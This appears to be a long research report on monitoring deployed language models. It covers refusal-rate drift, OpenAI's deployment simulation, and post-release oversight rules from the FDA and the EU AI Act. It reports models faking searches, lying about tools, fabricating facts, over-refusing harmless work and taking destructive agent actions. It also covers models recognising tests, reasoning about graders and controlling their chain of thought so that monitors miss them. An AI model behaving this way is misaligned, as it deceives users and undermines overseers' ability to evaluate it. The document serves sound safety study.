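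The prompt was "repeat after me:" followed by the page. From July to September 2025, Dai and colleagues sent it about every two weeks to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, and to GPT-5 after its release. They also sent DeepSeek a Chinese translation. Separately, they ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that labels text as violent, sexual and so on. Asking a model to copy an encyclopedia page controls exactly what it has to say, though it isn't a typical request.

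To code refusals, the team read the first set of responses from each model and listed refusal phrases, such as "I can't repeat", and error messages. They counted any later response containing one of these as a refusal. GPT-5's refusals were worded so differently from GPT-4.1's that the team needed an almost entirely new list.

GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which Dai and colleagues take as confirming OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. The reasons given in the refusals weaken that conclusion. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the page in 69.8% of its refusals, and GPT-5 in 5.2%. Without those cases, both rates are between 1.1% and 1.2%. Length may not always have been the real reason, since GPT-4.1 refused the page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated more than 380 longer ones. Even so, most of the apparent change in policy depends on how refusals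 citing length are counted.

The count also left out refusals that weren't worded as refusals. In February 2025 DeepSeek declined to repeat a page about Taiwan. By April it was replacing the page with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". A count based on a list of refusal phrases would record this change as a fall in refusals.

Two of the changes that Dai and colleagues detected had no public explanation. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic had about ten pages, so refusals probably rose from two pages to six. If four pages changed to refusals and none changed back, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.125. With 421 topics, some will also jump by chance. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no similar rise.

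The evidence on abortion is better. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse two pages in that category and GPT-4.1 refused three. The team then sent four pages to GPT-4.1 100 times each:

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Never refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Never refused | 0 |

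If GPT-4.1 had always refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75% of the time, the chance of no refusals in even three earlier runs would have been less than 2%, so its behaviour probably did change. The cause is unknown. Texas was passing a bill on abortion medication that week, but the timing is the only evidence of a link.

A full run cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues warn that repeating every prompt could multiply the cost by a hundred. Repeating only the suspicious prompts is much cheaper. For example, sending ten pages 100 times each takes 1,000 requests, about a third as many as one ordinary run.

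### Separating news from model changes

Models with web search can change their answers because the world has changed. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, which asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024, during the US presidential campaign. They separated questions whose answers should stay the same throughout the campaign from those whose answers might change with events. If answers to the first kind change, the model or its instructions have probably changed.

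Cen and colleagues found both gradual and sudden changes. Some coincided with announced updates, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across many questions, so a monitor that tracked only refusals could have missed them.

### What a rise in refusals can mean

The easiest explanation to test is input drift, such as a change in the languages people use. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused 2% of medical questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but 0.44% across nine languages. More questions in Zulu would therefore raise the overall refusal rate, though the Zulu figure comes from only eight refusals. A company can rule out this cause by checking whether refusals have also risen on its fixed probes.

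If they have, the next possible cause to check is a separate filter. Signs of one include error codes, identical wording on unrelated topics, and a model that answers the same prompt through another route. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a model that refused all 15 times it was asked to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. Through the developer interface, the same version gave the claim a score of 25 without objecting. The cause could have been a filter or a hidden system prompt, but it was probably not the weights.

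Refusals by a filter can also make a model seem less capable. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals by its safeguards as wrong answers.

Retraining a model for an unrelated purpose can make it refuse more or less often. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a version of Llama-70B trained to sound warmer refused 50 of 14,000 medical exam questions, down from 633. On trivia questions, its refusals rose from 18 to 80. A warmer version of Mistral-small refused more often on all four tests. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so part of the change may be in how the models worded their refusals.

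A deliberate rule change tends to affect one subject. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Claude. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differed mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or a toxin or protein from a tightly regulated organism. In May 2026 they sent each request five times to three versions of Claude Opus, always with the same system prompt.

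| Share refused | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless target | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline target | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use target | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going by the majority of the five answers to each request, Opus 4.7 refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had not, and none changed the other way, a difference that chance can't explain. It is unclear whether the model or a filter changed, because 99.8% of the refusals across the Claude models cited safety policy in much the same way, which suggests a few standard templates.

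The results also can't show what Anthropic intended. The company may have wanted stricter rules on biology without wanting the model to refuse more work on harmless human proteins. Calling a change intended requires a dated rule or announcement that covers the affected requests. Intent can also be ambiguous, as with Grok's February edit, which an employee made deliberately and the company disowned.

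A company can also change its policy without any refusals, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards. Detecting such a change requires grading the quality of the answers.

### Wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance

A refusal rate mixes good refusals with bad ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are harmful and two versions of a model each refuse 50 requests:

| | Version A | Version B |
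|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5 of 950 | 40 of 950 |
| Total refusal rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrongful compliance | 10% | 80% |
| Wrongful refusal | 0.5% | 4.2% |

A dashboard that displayed only the total would not show the switch from A to B. Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the rate on harmless ones. For Claude Opus, it fell from 0.667 in version 4.6 to 0.234 in version 4.7. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored only 0.038 because it refused 94.6% of all requests. Grok 4.20 refused less than half and scored 0.787, the highest of the 19 models.

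J gives both errors equal weight, though helping someone make a toxin is far worse than wrongly refusing a biologist. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so this test could not have shown any safety benefit from Opus 4.7's stricter behaviour. Some of those requests also had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing all of them isn't clearly right.

Studies that track only one of the errors can easily mislead. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors, and warned that harm scores make a model that refuses often look better than it is, because a refusal counts as harmless. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured both errors on prompts about demographic groups. Wrongful refusals rose from 6.62% in Llama-2-7B to 8.61% in Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. The paper concludes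 that such behaviour is fairly stable within a model family, but the jump between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 shows that a team can't rely on this when it upgrades.

Wrongful refusals can drive users away, and operators can estimate this effect from their own logs. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, did so using cases where a model refused some prompts but answered nearly identical ones. For about half of the models with precise enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. For one model, refusals appeared to make users more likely to continue, but only because persistent users kept retrying the refused request. Continued use is therefore a poor measure of whether a refusal was right.

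Many answers are neither refusals nor full compliance. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17% of the dual-use requests in *RefusalBench* and gave partial help with warnings on 64.3%. In a yes-or-no count, that partial help counts as compliance, whether the model left out the dangerous step or only added a caution before it. A monitor needs at least a third category for partial help, and people need to read a sample of the answers in it.

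## OpenAI's deployment simulation: forecasting misbehaviour and checking the forecast after release

Release tests mostly use prompts that somebody chose, and live monitoring starts only once users have the new model. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which uses real traffic to test a model before release. The company replays recent ChatGPT conversations with the new model, forecasts how often the model will misbehave, and checks the forecast after launch. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Outsiders can't rerun the main experiments because the conversations are private.

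### From old conversations to a forecast

1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list, freezes the grader's instructions for each behaviour, and counts how many replies the grader flags.
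5. After the release, the team runs the same graders on live conversations with the new model.

The forecast rate is the share of replayed replies that the grader flags, and the realised rate is the share of live replies that the same grader flags after release. For hateful content from GPT-5.4, the forecast rate was 25.1 per 100,000 replies and the realised rate was 39.0. The error is the larger rate divided by the smaller, here 1.55, so overestimates and underestimates count equally.

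The study covers the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The team tracked 20 behaviours: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine behaviours related to honesty and alignment, such as inventing facts. GPT-5 did the grading. For the honesty and alignment behaviours, it also read the tested model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

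The forecasts for the earlier releases are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The team therefore made its main forecasts after the release but before seeing the live results.

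### Rises and falls

OpenAI already predicted whether a behaviour would become more common by comparing how often the old and new models fail on "challenging prompts", which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the actual rate after release changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all the tracked behaviours that changed this much, including those the challenging prompts don't cover, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

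Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concern extremism. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. This is a real weakness, because a test that every model passes completely can't be used to predict a rise. But without extremism, the simulation got 9 out of 10 directions right and the challenging prompts got 7. For GPT-5.4 alone, counting small changes as well as large ones, each method got seven of the nine directions right.

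The 92% also applies only to behaviours that turned out to change a lot, and a release manager, who has only the forecasts, can't know which those will be. Going by the paper's rounded figures, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The direction was right in 10 of those 12, but the actual change was that large in only 7. None of the three large falls forecast for GPT-5.2 happened.

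### No overall gain over the previous rate

OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 and that forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The behaviours range from a few cases per 100,000 replies to more than 300, so any method that can tell common behaviours from rare ones will have a high correlation.

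A fairer comparison is with the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Error of simulation | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
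| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Across all 20 behaviours, the median error for GPT-5.4 was about 1.5 for both methods. The largest error was 21 for the simulation and about 5 for "no change".

The registered test gave the same verdict. It scored each forecast by how improbable the forecast made the live results. If the forecast probability is $p$ and the grader flags $K$ of $N$ live replies, the score is

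$$-\frac{K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than "no change" on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. To judge whether it had any real advantage, the team took the 20 differences in score and tried every combination of plus and minus signs, since each sign would be a coin toss if the methods were equally good. In 66% of the combinations, the simulation did at least as well as it really had (p = 0.66). There was thus no evidence of an overall gain from the simulation.

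This doesn't prove the two methods are equally good, because twenty behaviours make a weak test and the score gives most weight to the common ones. The 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts hurt the simulation's score more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, because fabricated facts were nine times as common. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured the simulation, but removing the worst misses would improve any forecaster's average.

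Williams and colleagues partly attribute the result to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. They note that the simulation beat "no change" on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by at least 1.5 times, but on only 3 of the other 9. The grouping partly produces this split, because "no change" is by definition wrong by at least 1.5 times on every behaviour in the first group and by less on every behaviour in the second.

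The simulation did better when compared with forecasts based on the challenging prompts. The team made those forecasts by converting the test results into rates, using the relationship between the two in earlier releases. The simulation's forecasts were better for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). But the team corrected a mistake in the conversion after seeing the live results, so it doesn't treat this as a confirmed finding. The forecasts of 6 March were the only ones made before the release, and their p-values were 0.64 against "no change" and 0.13 against the challenging prompts.

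The paper discloses its errors, including one in the registered file, which gave the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the "no change" forecast look much worse than it was. Correcting the rate raised the main p-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had run a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but the actual rate more than tripled to 35.2.

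An error like this can have two sources. The conversations may have changed, because users ask a new model different things and the earlier replies in each conversation now come from that model. Or the replay may not reproduce the live service, with its tools and software settings. The team separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own live conversations. The full error is then a product of two ratios:

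$$\frac{\text{replay on old conversations}}{\text{live}} = \frac{\text{replay on old conversations}}{\text{replay on new conversations}} \times \frac{\text{replay on new conversations}}{\text{live}}$$

Suppose the live rate is 30, a replay on the new model's own conversations gives 10, and a replay on the old conversations gives 12. The change in conversations raises the forecast by a factor of 1.2 (12 ÷ 10), and the imperfect replay lowers it by a factor of 0.33 (10 ÷ 30). Their product is 0.4, a 2.5-fold underestimate. Comparing only the forecast with the live rate would not show that the two errors partly cancel.

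In the real data, imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was that it generated the replies with different software from the live service. It has since fixed this. The forecast for lying about tools was almost exact, so the fault did not affect every behaviour that involves tools.

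Newer conversations would probably help too. The team sampled from the whole period the old model was live, but typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt during a model's life may explain part of that variation. Because behaviour varies from week to week, the realised rate also describes only the two weeks from 12 to 26 March.

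### Searching for unknown problems

The audit in step 3 is meant to find misbehaviour that nobody has already listed. When the team ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have known about that behaviour before releasing the model. The audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations found no new misbehaviour.

How reassuring that is depends on how good the audit is. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 should occur about 20 times in a sample of 700,000, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The team assumed that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, and concluded that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misalignment above that rate. The arithmetic is correct, but the only evidence for the assumption is that the audit found one fairly common behaviour, which OpenAI already knew about.

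### Whether a model can tell that it is in a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is the best reason to replay real conversations instead of writing artificial ones. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and searched it for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about graders or oversight.

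| Source of conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The traditional tests were recognisable as tests mostly because of their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. In live traffic, the false alarms mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

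These figures come from the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay than chats because one task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files and online services. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

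OpenAI used sessions from employees working with Codex, its coding agent, to test how realistic the simulations were. A judge model saw a real and a simulated ending and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

Later results were not quite as good. In simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was about 42%. Evaluation awareness was also higher. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks in September 2026, it found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Astra's rate was 12 times higher,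 which suggests that it often detected something artificial in the replays.

This matters for the main result, in which Astra received 34 flags for severe misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Severe misbehaviour is an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This supports the result, but OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. A chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that the model didn't suspect one.

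There has been one rough check of an agent forecast. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real sessions showed an increase of similar size. The system card doesn't give the figures.

### Grader error on rare behaviours

Most of the tracked behaviours are so rare that a very accurate grader can still be wrong most of the time. The grader in the earlier example, which catches all 10 harmful replies in every 100,000 but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones, adds about 100 false labels, so only 9% of its flags are correct. In general, if the true rate is $\pi$, the grader catches a share $s$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the share of flags that are correct is

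$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For 90% of the flags to be correct in this example, the grader could wrongly flag only about one harmless reply in 90,000.

Checking the forecast after release doesn't reveal this problem, because the same grader produces both numbers. If 5 per 100,000 replayed replies and 20 per 100,000 live ones are harmful, and the grader wrongly flags about 100 more in each set, the measured rates are about 105 and 120. The forecast then appears to be off by a factor of 1.14 when it is really off by a factor of 4. A forecast can therefore look accurate mainly because the grader makes the same number of mistakes before and after release.

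OpenAI's real graders must be better than this for the rarest behaviours. The extremism grader flagged 4.6 live replies per 100,000, so it wrongly flagged at most that many, or about one in 22,000. Most of its flags could still be wrong. People can check by reading the flagged replies, which takes little time when there are about 110. Finding the harmful replies that the grader missed takes much longer, because they are scattered among nearly 100,000 others.

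OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that its labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours, and that the grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, suggests that this may be partly because removing personal details from conversations leads the grader to flag invented facts where there are none, which may affect one model more than another.

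The same report measured how often the monitor for coding agents misses severe cases. The monitor gave a severe rating 97.6% of the time on 21 real sessions that people had labelled as severe, and 69% of the time on 63 borderline cases. The team then removed each known type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to simulate a new type. The monitor still flagged 95% of the severe cases as at least moderately serious, but rated fewer than half as severe. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read the sessions rated severe, so they could easily miss a new kind of misbehaviour even if the monitor had flagged it.

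### Conversations that the forecast leaves out

The study used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, after software had removed account details and identifying information. The study excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees, requests from developers' own products and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect privacy, but people may well use temporary chats for their most sensitive questions. The check after release used the same filtered traffic, so it doesn't measure how wrong the forecasts are for everyone else. Companies that build on OpenAI's models also get no forecast for their own users.

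The replay also stops after one reply, so users never react to the new model. This may be a serious limitation for behaviour that builds up over a long conversation. Switching to replays of GPT-5.4's own conversations, which included users' reactions to its earlier replies, changed no rate by more than about 2.5 times, and early trials with several replayed turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But a model with new tools or a very different manner could change conversations much more than GPT-5.4 did.

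The forecast covers only the 20 behaviours the graders check for. These include encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, but not sycophancy, the fault in GPT-4o's April 2025 update. OpenAI also says the method can't forecast failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use deliberately hostile tests for those.

Outsiders can use a version of the method with public data to make rough forecasts, but only OpenAI can check them against live traffic. The team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, which is only modestly better than chance. Outside auditors usually can't see the chain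 of thought, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the GPT-5.5 report, it called the method "still experimental" and admitted that some estimates had significant biases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it changed how it used the results, comparing simulations of the new and old models so that any constant bias would cancel out.

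Judging by the figures for GPT-5.4, this correction can help. In simulations, the harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. The same correction would have made the forecast for non-violent wrongdoing less accurate.

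For disallowed content, the GPT-5.6 report forecast two statistically significant changes. Sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The significance test used a 10% threshold with no correction for multiple comparisons, so with ten behaviours, chance alone could produce about one such result. OpenAI judged that the rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk.

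The replay seems to have improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. But these errors show only how well the replay reproduces a model that is already live. OpenAI said it could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software since making them, and promised to prioritise such checks in future. Two months later, the safety and alignment sections of the GPT-6 Astra report included a simulation of internal coding work, but no forecast for ChatGPT traffic and no check of the forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol.

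## Rules that require monitoring after release: medical devices, EU law and developers' risk thresholds

OpenAI decides whether to forecast a model's behaviour and whether to check the forecast. Makers of medical software have less freedom. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve their future updates in advance, but only if they commit to testing those updates. The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring and incident reports for some AI systems, though many of these duties have not yet taken effect. For the most capable general models, much still depends on risk thresholds that developers set themselves.

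### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for each significant change to a medical device. This requirement is poorly suited to a model that the manufacturer wants to retrain every year. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains the alternative, a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make changes that the FDA has approved in advance.

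The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device's application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that some changes still require a new application. Changes are suitable for a plan if they are specific enough to test and don't alter the device's intended use. Retraining on newer images is a typical example.

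Suppose a company sells a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. The FDA has cleared it for X-ray machines from two manufacturers. The company wants to retrain the model every year and to add a third manufacturer's portable machines. Its plan might contain the following:

| Part of the plan | Contents |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the same network on new images; accept images from one more type of machine; still only sort the queue, and only for adults |
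| Methods | Test on images from hospitals that supplied no training data; have three radiologists settle the right answers; release to five hospitals for a month before the rest |
| Assessment of effects | The new version might miss collapses on the portable machines, or get worse on the old ones; a separate test covers each risk |

The plan also fixes the limits before anyone trains the new version. The company then runs the tests:

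| Test | Limit | Result, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of collapses found, old machines | Rule out a loss of 2 points | +1.4 points (−0.6 to +3.4) |
| Share of collapses found, portable machines | Whole interval at or above 85% | 182 of 200, or 91% (86.2–94.2%) |
| Share of healthy lungs flagged | Whole interval at or below 10% | 150 of 2,000, or 7.5% (6.4–8.7%) |

The first result comes from running both versions on the same 500 collapses. The new version detected 16 that the old one missed, but missed 9 that the old one detected. All three results are within the limits, so the company can release the update without a new application.

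The number of test images matters as much as the limit. If the company had only 60 images of collapses from portable machines and the model found 55 of them, the share would be slightly higher, at 91.7%, but the interval would start at 81.9% and the update would fail. Even 200 images may be too few, because a model that truly finds 90% of collapses would pass only about 56% of the time with 200 images and about 86% with 400. The company therefore has good reason to collect more images before it tests. As with any release gate, it can't keep retesting until the model passes.

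Monitoring after release is easier here than for a chatbot, because radiologists read every X-ray anyway and their reports show which collapses the program missed. Suppose the hospitals find 400 collapses a month. The plan could require the company to restore the old version if the program flagged fewer than 346 of them. If the program still finds 90% of collapses, this rule raises a false alarm in about 1% of months. If the true share falls to 85%, the rule has just under an 80% chance of detecting the fall in any given month. The company should also count each type of machine separately, since the overall average could hide a fault on the portable machines.

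The labels can be wrong, though, because a radiologist who trusts the program may look less carefully at an X-ray it didn't flag and miss the same collapse the program missed. An occasional second reading of unflagged images would show how often this happens.

If the company wants the program to look for tumours, or to examine children, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan covers neither. The approach would also be hard to use for a device that relies on a hosted language model. The manufacturer has to describe each change and test it before release, but the model's provider may change the service without telling anyone. The manufacturer would need a contract that guarantees a fixed version, or a copy of the model's weights on its own servers.

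### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

The AI Act's equivalent duties apply to high-risk AI systems. Annex III covers systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I covers systems that are regulated products or safety components of such products, which would include the X-ray program.

The current text of *Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, to study how it interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks. A manufacturer that already monitors its product under another EU safety law can add the AI checks to its existing plan.

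Article 72 gives no error rate, sample size or testing schedule, so one provider's monitoring plan could detect a 2-point fall in accuracy while another's misses a 20-point fall. The original Act empowered the Commission to set a harmonised template for these plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated reason was to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. This flexibility is sensible for systems as different as an exam grader and a lift controller, but it leaves the most important choices to the companies being regulated.

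The reporting rule is more exact. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which reproduces the text, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within a fixed number of days after learning of the incident. A separate code of practice, for the developers of the most advanced general models, has similar deadlines:

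| Incident | High-risk systems | Advanced general models, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later study of the cause. This rule restricts investigations and doesn't clearly forbid an emergency rollback. A provider that rolls back should keep the faulty version, its settings and its logs so that investigators can establish what went wrong.

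The deadline depends on when the provider or the system's user learns of an incident, so a company that never looks for failures will have few to report. This could often matter, judging by Bajaj's collection of incidents, about half of which people discovered only weeks or months later. Article 72 should reduce the problem by requiring providers to collect data actively. But providers would not have to report most of the changes described in earlier sections, because a chatbot can become more flattering, or refuse twice as many harmless questions, without causing a serious incident.

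The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on incident reports for high-risk systems. It published a draft that September but had not issued the final version by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

The July 2026 amendments postponed the main rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponement does not cover Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter and had a general starting date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, therefore records both duties as applicable to certain regulated products since that date.

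Other parts of the Act make it unlikely that these duties bind anyone yet. The postponed rules include the article that defines a high-risk system and the requirements that a provider's monitoring has to check. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems that reach the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design changes significantly after that. This exemption would cover every high-risk system on sale in December 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* fits this reading, because it lists enforcement as starting in August 2026 for general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy, but not for high-risk systems.

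| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of high-risk systems (Article 72) | No practical effect until December 2027 or August 2028, on the more plausible reading |
| Incident reports for high-risk systems (Article 73) | The same |
| Safety duties for the most advanced general models | In force since August 2025, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| The same duties for models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Providers have until 2 August 2027 |

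Under the exemption for older systems, a hiring program that reaches the market in November 2027 can stay outside the monitoring rules for as long as its design doesn't change significantly, even though its results may get worse as applicants change. Older systems for public authorities still have to comply by August 2030. The exemption gives providers a legal reason to find out when a hosted model changes, since a large enough change might bring the whole system under the Act. The amendments don't specify whether a model provider's unannounced update would count as a change in the design of a customer's system.

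### The code of practice for advanced models

The duties already in force concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely because a model is so capable or so widely used. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report incidents. They can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). The code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a provider may use other suitable methods instead.

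Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards (ALLAI, 2025). The developer must define measurable tiers for each risk, based on the model's capabilities, before it has the test results. It should release the model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the developer chooses what counts as acceptable, though setting that level early at least prevents the developer from raising it just before launch.

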